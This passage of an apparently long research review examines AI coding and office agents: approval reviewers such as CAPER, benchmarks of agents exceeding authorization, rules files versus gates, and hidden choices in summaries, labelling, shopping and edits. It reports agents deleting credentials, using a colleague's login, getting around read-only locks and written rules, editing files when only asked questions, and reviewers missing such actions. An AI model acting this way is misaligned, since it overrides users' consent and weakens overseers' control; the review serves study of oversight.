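Further tests suggest that missing facts mattered more than strictness. When CAPER's reviewing model saw only the conversation, it blocked 61.8% of the harmless twins, and 17.6% of the dangerous tasks still ended in harm. Adding a report of the observed effects reduced those figures to 1.0% and 7.8%. When a model instead predicted the effects by reading the files, harm fell to 3.9%, but the reviewer still blocked 61.8% of the harmless twins. Apparently, a prediction was often not enough for the reviewer to allow a harmless command.

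In one case, a user asked the agent to update a database by running "make migrate". The command also deleted three tables. Claude Code's reviewer allowed it because the agent was running exactly what the user had asked for. CAPER's report showed the database shrinking from 32 to 20 kilobytes, and the reviewer blocked the command. The agent then made a backup and ran only the script that did the update. The user had authorized the command without knowing it would delete tables, and a reviewer that only compared the command's wording with the request could not detect the problem.

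The sandbox added about half a second to each allowed command, and the reviewing model typically took about three seconds to decide. CAPER also stopped some useful work. On SABER, the agent safely completed 48.6% of tasks with CAPER and 57.4% without any approval, because it declined or paused more often with CAPER. CAPER can undo only what happens inside the sandbox, not a sent email or payment. It also leaves direct file edits to the agent's ordinary permission rules, so it would not by itself close the gap that AmPermBench exposed.

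OpenAI's reviewer misses different actions, because it evaluates an action only when the agent asks to cross the sandbox boundary. Wu and colleagues left it out of their comparison because most of the harm in their benchmarks comes from actions inside the project folder, which the reviewer would never evaluate.

### Poor reading or missing consent

The remaining errors could occur because the reviewer misread the user's words or because the user never said what they wanted. A better model would help with misreading, but where consent is missing, someone has to ask the user or write a rule.

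Anthropic's misses fit both explanations. Under its own strict rule, "clean up the PR" does not authorize a force-push, so the reviewer applied the rule wrongly. But some users who say this probably do want a force-push to tidy the history, while others would be horrified. Always blocking it would frustrate the first group, and always allowing it would harm the second. This may be why the engineers found no wording whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks.

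In AmPermBench, clearer wording did not reliably reduce unsafe actions. They ran in 80.8% of cases when the request was an explicit command, 72.7% when it was somewhat less explicit, and 87.8% when it was only a hint. Often the reviewer did not know which items the request covered. The agent could look this up, but the reviewer never received the result. Anthropic withholds these results to keep untrusted text away from the reviewer, so it cannot simply pass along everything the agent has read.

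AuthorizationPairs supports both explanations too. Six of the eight reviewers misread evidence they had been given. The best two made no such mistakes, so a deployer who uses a strong model and supplies the facts can probably remove most errors of this kind. Some disagreement would remain, since the three specialists who labelled the 200 versions all agreed on 186 and had to discuss the other 14.

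A useful next experiment would give careful people the cases a deployed reviewer missed, along with exactly the text the reviewer had. Correct answers from them would show that the reviewer had misinterpreted the text. If they could not decide either, a stronger model would not help, because it would have the same information.

Companies can record some kinds of consent in advance, such as which storage locations are safe or how large a refund Leah may approve. The bookkeeper's case is harder to prepare for. CAPER could accurately report that the agent had changed one invoice from "unpaid" to "paid", but the instruction "file this month's invoices" leaves open whether a typed "settled, thanks" is enough proof of payment. Even the best reviewer could conclude only that the bookkeeper had not given permission. It would then have to block the change, and the agent would have to ask her instead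 of looking for another way to finish the job.

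## Experiments on agents that go beyond the task

In 2026 several groups gave agents harmless requests and measured how often the agents attempted something nobody had authorized. The share of runs in which this happened ranged from 0% to 94%, depending mostly on the situation. The product often affected the rate more than the model inside it did.

### The tidy-up test

In *Overeager Coding Agents*, Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave coding agents a casual request to tidy a folder of five files. Two files were rubbish and two belonged to the project. The fifth looked like a leftover but held the only copy of the credentials for a live system. A careful agent would delete the rubbish and ask about the rest. In the example runs, three of the four agent products destroyed the credentials. Claude Code, running Claude Sonnet 4.6, deleted every file in the folder.

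An ordinary skill test would count these runs as successes because the rubbish is gone. *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (2026), which tests agents on vague requests to maintain software systems, therefore counts a run as a "safe success" only if the agent does the right thing and nothing more. *OverAct* (2026) divides the number of tools an agent called by the smallest number the task needed. An agent that calls a wrong tool can still get a perfect score of 1, because the score depends only on how many tools it calls.

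Qu and colleagues call an action overeager if the request does not authorize it, expressly or by implication. The action must also either change something, such as a file or a running program, or read a place the researchers had marked as sensitive, such as stored passwords. Plans that the agent never carries out do not count.

The benchmark has 500 scenarios covering 24 kinds of behavior, including deleting too much, collecting credentials and weakening safety checks. The researchers tested 15 combinations of six models and four products (Claude Code, Codex CLI, Gemini CLI and the open-source agent OpenHands), for about 7,500 runs. They switched off the products' permission gates, so the results show what agents attempt, including any actions a reviewer would have blocked.

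Software scored each run by comparing the agent's actions with a list of forbidden ones. Two people then rechecked 50 runs, 25 of which the software had flagged. They confirmed 19 of the flagged runs and found no violations in the others, so the published rates are probably somewhat too high.

### Stating what the agent may do

Qu and colleagues first wrote the permitted scope into each request, in a passage labelled "Scope of consent". They suspected that agents were following this text instead of working out the limits themselves, so they ran 76 scenarios in Claude Code with and without the passage, changing nothing else.

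| Model in Claude Code | Overreach with the scope stated | Overreach without it |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.6 | 0.0% | 17.1% |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 3.9% | 21.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 3.9% | 15.8% |

Although this is a flaw in the test from a researcher's point of view, it is good news for deployers, because a few lines of text prevented most of the overreach.

The effect was much smaller in the full benchmark, where the wording, the number of files and the available temptations also varied. With GLM-4.6, the rate was 14.4% when the limits were unstated and about 11.8% when they were explicit, a gap that chance could explain. Qu and colleagues had picked the 76 scenarios by hand and treat the larger effect as an upper bound. That larger effect was also unstable, since the rate without the passage was 6.6% instead of 21.1% in a repeat with MiniMax-M2.7.

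Stating the scope is still worthwhile for a deployer because it takes almost no effort. The wording also matters, because a user will only think to write "don't delete the credentials" if they remember that the old file exists. An instruction to "delete only temporary files" protects that file even if everyone has forgotten it.

### Products that ask and products that proceed

The second main result is about the product built around the model. Qu and colleagues classify OpenHands as asking before it continues and the other three products as proceeding by default.

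| Product | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | MiniMax-M2.7 | GLM-4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 27.7% | 11.8% | 12.8% |
| Gemini CLI | 10.4% | 10.0% | 13.1% |
| Codex CLI | 5.4% | 6.6% | 13.5% |
| OpenHands | 1.1% | 0.2% | 4.5% |

With these three models, the products that proceed by default overreached in 5.4–27.7% of runs, compared with 0.2–4.5% for OpenHands. Sonnet 4.6's rate rose from 1.1% to 27.7% when only the product changed. OpenHands completed 74.8% of tasks, slightly more than the others, so its low rates did not come from leaving work undone, although Qu and colleagues excluded its runs that timed out.

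A deployer who uses instructions to separate routine tasks from consequential ones therefore cannot assume that the same text will work equally well in every product. Instructions that are adequate for a product that stops when in doubt may leave too many decisions to the model in one that continues.

The rates are also a poor guide to severity. Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6 overreached most often but set off only 14 of the traps that the researchers graded critical. Gemini CLI with Gemini 2.5 Pro overreached in 16.9% of runs and set off 55 critical traps.

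*Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (2026) provides separate evidence that asking the user helps. It compared 24 combinations of models, settings and products. Agents exceeded their authorization in 13.9% of runs where they consulted the user and 21.7% of runs where they did not. The gap remained after adjustment for the model, the product and the type of task. A cautious agent could both ask more and overstep less, so asking may not itself cause the difference. Ordinary pressures led agents to exceed their authorization more often than malicious instructions did.

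### Looking for overreach on purpose

In *SNARE*, the same researchers (Qu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) then built a system that searches for requests likely to cause overreach. They ran each of four products with each of five models, 500 times per pair. Overreach occurred in 19.5% of the 10,000 runs, and the rate ranged from 4.8% to 57.2% across pairs.

These rates are higher than ordinary use would produce, for three reasons. The first is the choice of scenarios. For each pair, the software tracked which kinds of scenario had caused overreach and used those more often. It spread 360 of the 500 runs evenly over the 24 kinds and could direct the other 140 to the kinds that had caused the most overreach. Suppose half the kinds cause overreach 10% of the time and the other half 30%. Spreading all 500 runs evenly would give an overall rate of 20%, but directing the 140 to the worse half would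 give 22.8%. The difference would be larger if a few kinds were much worse than the rest.

Qu and colleagues also added pressure to each scenario, such as an urgent deadline, a claim that the request came from a senior manager, or bait files. One addition was "Feel free to clean up anything else", which a reasonable agent could read as permission to delete more.

Finally, they widened the definition to count any file the agent added or deleted without a request, even one the user would have welcomed. Agents often create such files. *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026), a test of coding agents on ordinary work, found unrequested draft or test scripts in up to 79% of runs on system tasks.

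OpenHands had the lowest rates in the first benchmark and by far the highest in the second, where it averaged 36.2% against 11.2–16.1% for the other products. With Sonnet 4.6, its rate rose from 1.1% to 42.8%. The wider definition may explain some or all of this reversal, but the tests also differed in other ways. A deployer choosing a product should at least check whether a published rate counts stray files or lost credentials.

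### When a question becomes an order

Both benchmarks used artificial folders, and a capable model may behave differently if it recognises a test. In *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits*, Lim and Neo (2026) instead took 100 real sessions recorded between developers and Claude Code and cut each one partway through. The model under test then continued the work, while a second model played the user and supplied the results of the tool calls.

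Lim and Neo put three models into three situations in each of the 100 sessions, for a total of 900 audits. Only five contained any remark suggesting the model might have suspected a test.

| Situation | What counted as overreach | Rate per 100 audits | Model with the highest rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent's login fails and a colleague's is within reach | Using the colleague's login | 1–6 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
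| The file the agent has to edit is read-only | Unlocking the file or getting around the lock | 87–94 | GPT-5.6 Terra |
| The user only asks "how" or "why" questions | Changing any file | 6–31 | Kimi K3 |

Kimi K3 treated questions as orders in 31 of 100 audits, DeepSeek V4 Pro in 15 and GPT-5.6 Terra in 6. In one case, a user asked how feasible a change would be, and DeepSeek V4 Pro replied that it had already made the change. In another, a user asked why the agent had chosen a certain design, and Kimi K3 edited three files. The models' standing instructions told them to make the smallest change that fulfilled the request, and answering a question requires no change.

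People often phrase requests as questions, though, and some of these users might have been pleased. The human who checked ten of these audits disagreed with the automated judge on three, because the agent had changed only comments or documentation, which the human did not count as a real change. By that standard, only about 55% of the judge's positive verdicts were right. If that rate held for Kimi K3, its 31 would fall to about 17, but ten audits are too few to rely on.

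The same misreading could matter more outside coding. If the bookkeeper asks "Why is this invoice still marked unpaid?", she may want an explanation, and an agent that marks the invoice as paid has made a decision for her.

Average severity was low, between 1.38 and 1.53 for the three models on a scale from 1 to 10, and about seven audits in ten received a 1. Some cases were worse. DeepSeek V4 Pro once used a colleague's account to submit a user's code. When the user objected and asked whether the agent could close the submission, it used the colleague's account again to close it.

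The rates for the colleague's login may be too low, because in some audits the agent never found the login. The second model and the judges came from the same family as DeepSeek V4 Pro, which could have affected that model's results in either direction.

### The locked file and a written rule

The highest rates, 87–94%, are the hardest to interpret, because an agent that unlocks the file may be doing what the user wants. The user had asked for a change that required editing the file, and a read-only error can be a simple fault.

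Lim and Neo therefore repeated these audits with a project rule against editing read-only files or changing their permissions. GPT-5.6 Terra and DeepSeek V4 Pro completely stopped getting around the lock. Kimi K3 still did so in 13 of 100 audits, and in one of them it acknowledged the rule before looking for a way past it.

The rule had a far larger effect than the scope statements in Qu and colleagues' full benchmark, probably because it named the exact obstacle and action. It also made clear what the lock meant. Deployers can therefore gain a lot by writing down a specific boundary they can foresee, but the remaining 13% would be unacceptable if the file controlled payments.

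### A rules file against a gate

Many teams write such rules into a file that the agent reads when it starts. An alternative is a gate, a filter outside the agent that blocks forbidden requests regardless of what the agent has read. In *Markdown Is Not a Firewall*, Dhuri (2026) set out to compare the two approaches with all permission prompts switched off.

Three agents faced four temptations: a forbidden route around a refused request, a destructive shortcut, an instruction planted in the material they were reading, and a recommendation to install an unknown software package. Each agent worked with no rules file, a one-page rules file, or a neutral file of similar length. Each temptation had 15 runs under each condition. A gate could block the first three temptations but not the fourth.

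With the gate in place, agents rarely attempted forbidden requests, doing so in 3 of 45 runs without the rules file and 2 of 45 with it. All five runs involved OpenCode, an agent running a DeepSeek model, and the gate blocked every forbidden request. These numbers are too small to show whether the file prevented a third of attempts or none.

A script error further weakened the comparison. Dhuri had planned to run the first two versions both with and without the gate, but they ran only with it, so the results don't show how often those agents would have succeeded without it. With the neutral file and no gate, a forbidden request reached the simulated service in 7 of 45 runs, and the service rejected the request in three of them.

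One result hints that the file changed behaviour. In all five destructive-shortcut runs without the file, OpenCode used an access token it had found. In five runs with the file, no such token reached the service, although the gate blocked one attempt to use one.

The rules file also made Codex CLI fail more tests on ordinary coding tasks. It passed 99.0% of Dhuri's hidden tests without the file and 67.7% with it. One rule required a unique key on any request that someone might send twice, so that a repeat would have no effect. Codex CLI applied this rule to parts of the program where the task had not asked for it, and the tests then failed. The other three agents' pass rates changed by less than 2.5 percentage points with the same file.

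A rule meant to keep agents within limits had thus led one of them to add something nobody requested. Testing a rules file as a whole can miss this. *Do They Do as They Are Told?* (2026), a study of such files, found that compliance with individual instructions was "strongly bimodal", clustering at two levels instead of around an average. Deployers should separately check compliance with the few rules that matter most.

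### What agents do at a barrier

A gate also changes how the agent works, because the agent has to respond when it is refused. In *Permission Denied*, Davidovich, Amar and colleagues (2026) measured how much restrictions hinder agents. They tested 12 combinations of model and product on 89 tasks, three times each, at three levels of restriction. At the loosest level, the agent had full control of its computer. The middle level removed administrator rights. The strictest also limited network access to an approved list and made most of the file system read-only.

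Nobody told the agents about these policies, and they encountered each limit as an ordinary error message. The scores therefore measure success and cost under restriction, not willingness to obey. Under the strictest policy, task success fell by 7.1 to 18.3 percentage points and costs rose by 16% to 167% across all combinations. Grok 4.5 had the smallest drop in success but the largest rise in cost.

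Part of the loss was unavoidable because the strictest policy made seven tasks impossible. On the other 82 tasks, success fell from 72.5% to 65.1%. The agents seldom gave up. The share of runs that stopped early rose only from 2.4% to 2.7%, while the share that ran out of time rose from 12.0% to 16.4%. Runs that hit the network limit averaged 10.5 refusals.

Davidovich and colleagues read 200 restricted runs of two tasks and found that nearly all the extra cost came from workarounds. Agents built tools from source code when they could not download them, or used substitute data. Building a permitted tool is just persistence, but substituting data can change the result without breaking any access rule.

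The same persistence had a different effect in the locked-file audits, where an agent could often remove the lock itself. Davidovich and colleagues put their limits beyond the agent's control and tested them before each run. A deployer should assume an agent will keep trying after an error, and place important barriers where the agent cannot change them.

Research on such barriers has mostly focused on other threats. In *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents*, Rashidi (2026) reviewed 39 papers and found that none of those on access control addressed overreach on harmless requests.

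### Model, product, wording and situation

In the continuation audits, severity depended more on the situation than on the model. Each model's average severity score was 0.47–0.67 points higher in its worst situation than in its mildest, while the models never differed by more than 0.43 points within one situation. No model was the most cautious in every situation. For example, GPT-5.6 Terra was the least likely to treat a question as an order but the most likely to get around a locked file.

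Qu and colleagues estimated in *SNARE* that the product accounted for 56% of the explained variation in overreach and the model for 21%. The remaining 23% came from particular pairings of product and model, so a model that behaves well in one product may not do so in another. These shares depend on the scoring rule that put OpenHands last, and might change if the rule counted only serious harm.

The wording of instructions had the least consistent effect. A precise ban eliminated one kind of overreach in two models, but general statements of scope barely changed average overreach across varied tasks. Deployers can control the wording and choose the product, but they have much less control over which situations come up.

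None of these experiments measured how often ordinary work contains such temptations. Suppose one task in ten does, and the agent overreaches in 13% of those, a typical rate in the first benchmark. Then 1.3% of all tasks would involve overreach. If a reviewer checks 30 actions per task, and each task with overreach contains only one such action, about one in 2,300 reviewed actions would be overreach. That is lower than either frequency assumed earlier for automated reviewers. Most people would go weeks without seeing a case, but a company whose agents complete 1,000 tasks a day would have 13 a day to catch.

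## Experiments on choices hidden in mechanical work

Agents can also make consequential choices without overreaching. Suppose the bookkeeper tells her agent to enter each invoice in the ledger under the right type of expense. She has allowed it to write to the ledger, and anyone can correct an entry in seconds. But one invoice is for $3,000 of work on the roof. The firm may deduct the cost this year if the agent enters it as a repair, or over many years if the agent enters it as an improvement to the building.

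Writing the ledger entry here is permitted and harmless in form. The type of expense is a content choice, a decision about what goes into the entry. Permission systems mostly check actions, but the table lists five tasks in which the content can matter much more.

| Task | Permitted action | Content choice | Who usually makes it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summarise a care record | Write a summary | Which needs to mention, and how plainly | A social worker |
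| Label texts for a study | Record a label | Which texts belong in a category | Researchers and trained assistants |
| Buy something | Add an item to the basket | Which product suits the buyer | The shopper |
| Rework a document | Edit a file | What must stay the same | The document's owner |
| Add a feature to a program | Install or write code | Which tool or service to rely on | A senior engineer |

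Researchers have tested AI models on all five. Several of these experiments gave a model one text or web page at a time instead of running a full agent, but an agent doing the same work would rely on the same kind of model at that step.

### Summarising care records

When English social workers assess an older person's care needs, they write a short description of the person. For *Evaluating gender bias in large language models in long-term care*, Rickman (2025) took 617 of these descriptions from a London local authority and made a male and a female version of each, changing only the gender. Rickman left out records in which gender matters to the facts, such as those that mention a mastectomy. Four models then summarised every version at six maximum lengths, producing 29,616 summaries.

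Meta's Llama 3 showed no significant gender difference on any measure. Google's Gemma used 4.7% more physical-health terms and 8.1% more mental-health terms for men than for the same people described as women. It used the word "complex" 167 times for men and 105 times for women, and "unable" 373 times for men and 276 times for women. Two older models, BART and T5, also showed some differences.

Some individual pairs differed a great deal, even though the average differences were small. Gemma's summary of one man listed delirium, a chest infection and Covid-19, while the female version mentioned only "subsequent health complications". Gemma also described an 84-year-old man as living alone with poor mobility, a complex medical history and no care package, but described the matching woman as independent "despite her limitations".

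Care managers use such records to decide how quickly to act and how much care to offer, so a woman whose summary understates her needs could wait longer or receive less. Rickman did not measure care decisions, and notes that an in-person assessment should correct some, but probably not all, of the false impression. The models' output also varies from run to run, so any single pair may differ by chance, and the evidence of bias comes from the totals.

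A reviewer checking one summary for false statements would rarely find any. Rickman searched all the summaries for 54 medical terms and found only 18 cases in which a model had invented one. Gemma mostly left things out of women's summaries. A reviewer with the full notes could see that a woman's summary omitted delirium, but couldn't tell that Gemma would have mentioned it for a man.

*Sex and gender in digital mental health*, a commentary that discusses these results, concludes that selecting a model is a clinical decision. Whoever buys software for a council may not see it that way. One good result is also not enough to justify choosing a model, since Rickman cites other research that found more gender bias in Llama 3 when it summarised Wikipedia content. Both Llama 3 and Gemma date from 2024, so a council would have to test whatever model it uses now.

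### Labelling texts for research

Social scientists often turn texts into data by labelling them. To compare two parties' manifestos, for example, a team might mark each sentence as economic or not and then count the economic ones. Student assistants or experts used to do the labelling, and language models now do much of it.

In *Large Language Model Hacking*, Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025) tested whether studies that use a language model to label data reach the right conclusions. By "hacking" they mean reaching a wrong scientific conclusion because of how someone set up the model, whether by accident or on purpose. They had 18 models produce 13 million labels for 37 labelling tasks from 21 published studies. They used these labels to test 2,361 realistic hypotheses, such as whether Conservative manifestos take more right-wing economic positions than Labour ones, and compared each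 conclusion with the one that the reference labels supported.

The best models led to a wrong conclusion for about 31% of hypotheses, and the smallest for about half. Missing a real effect was more common than finding a false one. The risk of error ranged from 5% for detecting humour to over 65% for classifying ideology with some setups. Results close to the usual threshold for statistical significance were wrong nearly 70% of the time.

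An accurate model can still produce a false finding if its error rates differ between the groups being compared. Suppose two parties each devote 30% of their sentences to economics. A model correctly flags 90% of those sentences for both parties, but wrongly flags 5% of the first party's other sentences and 10% of the second's, perhaps because the second party uses more business vocabulary. The measured shares are then 30.5% for the first party and 34% for the second. With 2,000 sentences from each party, that difference is statistically significant, although the model labelled about 92% of the sentences correctly. With 1,000 from each, it would not be. More data reduces chance variation but not bias, so a larger study is more likely to report the false difference.

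Nobody could find this by reviewing labels one at a time, because each label is a single word in a table, most are right, and many of the wrong ones are debatable.

Someone who wants a particular result can get it fairly easily. By choosing among the tested models and a few rewordings of the prompt, Baumann and colleagues could produce a statistically significant result for 94.4% of the hypotheses with no real effect, and could reverse the direction of a real effect in 68.3% of cases. Yet the wording of the prompt explained less than 1% of the variation in accidental errors, so a careful prompt offers little protection. Trying several prompts and keeping the one that gives the desired result is still dangerous, and an agent told to repeat an analysis until it gives a clear result could do this without anyone intending to cheat.

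Baumann and colleagues tested 21 remedies, most of which reintroduce human work in some form. When they used only 100 human labels and no model labels, the rate of false findings was around 10%, compared with 30–40% when they mixed human and model labels without correction. Statistical methods that use the human labels to correct for the model's bias brought false findings down to the intended level, but raised the share of missed real effects by up to 60 percentage points. Even with 1,000 human labels, the overall error rate was about 20%. A researcher has to decide which error would be worse, which is another choice that can be left to the software's default settings.

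Few researchers seem to run such checks. Baumann and colleagues reviewed 93 papers on labelling with language models. Of these, 85 recommended the practice, and 48 of those 85 did not address validating the model.

### What shopping agents buy

A shopper who asks an agent for "a good office lamp" leaves nearly every choice to the agent. For *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025) built a mock online shop to find out how agents make those choices. Each page showed eight products in two rows of four, based on real Amazon listings. The researchers shuffled the positions, attached labels such as "Sponsored" at random and slightly changed prices, ratings and review counts. They told the agent to buy one product that would suit a typical person.

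All three models in the main experiment favoured the top row, but they differed on columns. GPT-4.1 favoured the first column and Claude Sonnet 4 the middle two. The researchers estimate that Claude Sonnet 4 would choose a product about five times as often in the middle of the top row as in the bottom right corner. A seller whose product moved up from the second row to the first could roughly double its price without Claude Sonnet 4 or GPT-4.1 choosing it less often. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, the same move would offset a price increase of only about 17%.

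Labels also affected agents' choices. For a product that an agent would normally choose 10% of the time, the shop's "Overall Pick" label raised the rate to between 20% and 43%, depending on the model. A "Sponsored" label lowered it to 8–9%. Following the shop's endorsement is not necessarily a mistake, because it may well carry information about quality, unlike a product's place in the second row of a shuffled page.

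Two follow-ups from 2026 examined the size of these effects. In *A Cue's Hidden Price*, Buecheler, Berbeglia and Guo (2026) measured how much of a price increase a sales phrase could offset. They showed a model two matched products, added one sentence to the description of one of them and raised that product's price until the model chose it only half the time. They added the sentence to each product equally often, and the product with the sentence appeared first in half of the trials. For each of six kinds of sentence, the product with the sentence won at least 95% of choices when prices were equal. However, the price increase needed to offset the sentence ranged from 1.6% to 21.4%, or from $2.40 to about $32 on a $150 pair of headphones. One of the largest premiums came from writing "9 out of 10 buyers keep it" instead of "1 out of 10 buyers returns it", although the two sentences state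 the same fact. The text models tested, including GPT-4o, were not the newest.

Wadi and Ma (2026) compared agents with real shoppers, using 7,000 sessions with five models. Both were less likely to look at listings further down the page, but the effect was smaller for the agents, which also searched more widely. Position affected the agents' choices mainly when the models ran at a low reasoning setting. A deployer can therefore reduce this bias by paying for more reasoning, but the user may never learn which setting the agent used.

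A purchase prompt like the one in Dots does not show any of this. If the lamp looks decent and the price is fair, the shopper has no reason to object, and the screen does not show the seven other lamps or why the agent passed over them.

A reviewer who checks purchases one at a time would sometimes have enough information to judge them. In Shimizu, HtaungKham and Fan (2026), *Preference Is Not Permission*, sixteen models shopped for clothes or hotels for a user with a known concern, such as shoes that run narrow. In some cases the reviews contradicted each other on that point or the page did not mention it. The models often bought anyway, even when they had marked the evidence as missing in a field of their output. Software could stop every purchase marked this way by reading that field. Fifteen people who took the user's role were more cautious than the models.

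### Edits that damage a document

Rearranging a document looks more mechanical than shopping, because the owner usually wants its contents to stay the same. Laban, Schnabel and Neville (2026), in *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate*, tested whether models keep the contents the same. They built 310 test cases in 52 fields, from accounting to music notation, and paired every edit with one that reverses it. In one case, a model splits a nonprofit's ledger into a file for each type of expense, then merges the files back in date order. A perfect model would return the original ledger, so any difference in meaning counts as damage.

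After ten such round trips, or 20 edits, the 19 models had damaged 50% of the content on average. The three strongest, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, had damaged 25% on average. That is between 1% and 2% per edit, but about 80% of the damage came from occasional failures that each added at least ten percentage points of damage. Gemini 3.1 Pro had at least one such failure in 38% of its runs, and GPT-5.4 in 55%.

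Weaker models mostly deleted content, while stronger ones more often altered it, which is harder to notice. Models did more damage to longer documents and to those that came with irrelevant files.

Some of these results are already dated. GPT-5.4 preserved 71.5% of the content, while GPT-4o, a model 16 months older, preserved 14.7%, and newer models have appeared since. Even then, 17 of the 19 models preserved Python code without loss. When Laban and colleagues gave four models tools for editing files and running code, the results got slightly worse, but the setup was basic, and a good commercial agent might do better.

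A reviewer that sees one action at a time could catch much of this damage by comparing the file before and after each edit. Rearranging a ledger should not change the number of entries or the total, so comparing these would reveal missing entries and most altered amounts, though not a changed description. Claude Code's auto mode does not check edits inside the project folder this way.

Most of what Laban and colleagues measured is plain error that nobody would have chosen, and their method misses some wrong choices. If a model files the roof work under office supplies, merging the files returns the entry to its old place, and the test records no damage. In a real office, nobody would merge the files again, so the entry would stay under office supplies.

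### Default tools in software projects

Developers often ask a coding agent to "add a database" without saying which one. Amplifying, a research firm that sells this kind of measurement to software makers, sent Claude Code 2,430 open-ended requests across 20 categories of tool without naming a product. When Claude Code picked an existing product, it often picked the same one. It chose GitHub Actions for automated testing and release in 94% of cases, and Stripe for payments in 91%.

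Claude Code sometimes or always wrote its own solution in 12 of the 20 categories. It did so every time for logins in Python projects. A company that accepts such code then has to maintain its own login system, perhaps without having discussed whether it wanted to.

Amplifying points out that Claude Code also installs the tool, connects it and saves the result, so the agent's choice tends to become the project's. Replacing a payment provider a year later can mean rewriting code and moving customer records. Ong's *How AI Coding Agents Actually Choose Your Stack* attributes the defaults to influences including training data, the state of the project, software vendors and any preferences the user has configured.

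*Latent Space*, a publication for AI engineers, surveyed which products current frontier models recommend. All the models gave the same first choice in 28 of 161 product categories. The models also tended to recommend their own makers' coding agents. Anthropic's models favoured Claude Code and OpenAI's favoured Codex, although some GPT models recommended Claude. An employee who recommended their employer's product would normally have to disclose the connection.

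Tool choices are the easiest to see in these experiments because an installation command contains the product's name. A deployer can require approval for every new outside service, but that rule would miss the home-made login system, because writing code inside the project is the agent's job.

### People make hidden choices too

These results should be compared with how people do the same work, not with a perfect clerk. Wadi and Ma's human shoppers paid more attention to rank than the agents did. The Dutch officials who once gave women smaller student grants were doing routine casework. *A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior*, another shopping experiment, varied prices, ratings and nudges that have long influenced people, and the agents responded to them too. Social workers leave things out of summaries, and research assistants disagree about labels. In many offices, the realistic alternative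 to a model's summary is that nobody reads the full record.

A model's choices are more uniform than those of a group of clerks. If one social worker plays down women's needs, colleagues may not, so a woman's care depends partly on who visits. But if a council uses one biased model, the bias affects every record the model summarises. A model's choices can also change suddenly. Allouah and colleagues found that when Google replaced a preview version of Gemini 2.5 Flash with the official release, the model switched from favouring the bottom row of the page to favouring the top, even though the shop and the instructions had stayed the same.

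A model's uniformity also makes it much easier to test than a person. A manager can't have a social worker assess the same client twice, once as a man and once as a woman, without the social worker noticing. Rickman did this with a model 617 times and published the code, so any council with suitable records can repeat the test on the model it uses, and would need to do so again after each update.

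### Sampling, comparison runs and stated criteria

The simplest way to look for hidden choices is to check a random sample of finished work against the originals. If 2% of summaries leave out a serious condition, someone who checks 150 of them has about a 95% chance of finding at least one. This takes much less time than approving every summary, so the checker can read each sampled summary properly. By the time the checker finds one that is faulty, however, others may already have influenced a decision. Sampling therefore suits work that continues for months, such as care records or bookkeeping, better than a single large purchase.

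A comparison run repeats a task after changing something that should not matter. An agent shopping for a lamp could shuffle the products and choose again. If it picks a different lamp, the user's instructions did not settle the choice, and the agent should ask. A research team could label its texts with two models and check whether its conclusion changes. Amplifying made this kind of comparison by asking Claude Code and Codex the same questions. It later gave two personal agents, OpenAI's Dots and Meta's Muse, the same request for an app. Dots published the app through OpenAI's hosting service, while Muse built it locally and tried to open a connection for outside visitors. A user who saw only one result might not have realised that there was a choice about how to host the app.

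Agreement between runs is weaker evidence than disagreement. Two models may choose the same payment provider because it is the best or because they learned from the same websites.

Stated criteria work best when they determine the result. In the mock shop, the newest models almost never failed to follow a stated budget, colour or brand. Telling them to ignore position had little effect. Adding an instruction to prioritise price made them more sensitive to price, but some position bias remained. Asking for "the cheapest lamp with at least 4.5 stars" leaves an agent little to choose, unlike telling it to "be unbiased". A council could similarly require every summary to list diagnoses, falls and the tasks a person cannot do alone, although Rickman did not test such a template.

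Shimizu and colleagues had people label example purchases as "don't buy", "confirm first" or "buy automatically", because writing out criteria for every purchase would take longer than shopping. They then trained a simple program on each person's labels. After 30 to 40 labels, it predicted that person's other labels with a median score of 0.79 out of 1, better than any of the 80 combinations of model and instruction they compared it with. Individual scores ranged from 0.61 to 0.93, and what the program learned about clothes did not carry over to hotels.

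A rule that the agent must ask about any building work over $1,000 would bring the roof invoice to the bookkeeper's attention. To write that rule, she first has to know that the agent makes choices that matter about building work, and she could learn this by reading a sample of last month's entries.

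## Records of real use, surveys and interviews

A sample of past work can also show what agents do across thousands of firms. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) covers millions of interactions from late 2025 and early 2026. Its broadest figures come from a random sample of 998,481 tool calls by agents that other companies built on Anthropic's models. Anthropic could analyse those calls only individually, but it could follow whole sessions in its own product, Claude Code.

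### Irreversible actions and human involvement

Anthropic's staff could not read the calls because of privacy rules, so Claude classified each one from the conversation around it. It classified 0.8% of the calls as irreversible actions, such as emailing a customer. It classified 80% as coming from agents with at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions or an approval step, and 73% as having a person involved in some way.

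In Anthropic's manual checks, Claude was nearly always right when it classified a call as having no person involved, but it sometimes counted a person as involved when nobody was. Anthropic therefore treats its figures on human involvement as upper limits. Claude also couldn't tell whether an action was real or part of a test, and it couldn't see checks that happened later in a customer's own systems.

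A share of 0.8% still means about 8,000 irreversible actions in the sample alone. At that rate, the invoice agent's 120 or so tool calls per batch would include about one. The share of tasks that contain an irreversible action could be much higher, because the 0.8% is a share of tool calls. A coding task with 300 file edits adds far more calls to the sample than a short task that ends with one email, and nearly half of the calls came from software engineering.

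The 0.8% figure is also not the share of consequential actions. Delivery notices can't be unsent, but most never need to be, and a reversible action, such as the wrong "paid" mark, can still do harm.

People were less involved in complex work. Claude detected human involvement in 87% of calls on the simplest tasks, such as editing one line of code, and in 67% on the most complex, such as writing a compiler. Anthropic suggests that approving each step becomes impractical as the number of steps grows. Complex tasks aren't necessarily high-stakes, but they leave the agent more choices that nobody foresaw.

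Claude also scored each call from 1 to 10 for risk and autonomy, and Anthropic averaged the scores over groups of similar calls. Few groups scored high on both. Agents that retrieved patients' medical records averaged 4.4 for risk and 3.2 for autonomy. Agents that traded cryptocurrency for profit averaged 2.2 for risk and 7.7 for autonomy. The trades may have been simulated, but if they were real, the owners of the money might have scored them differently.

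### What changes with experience

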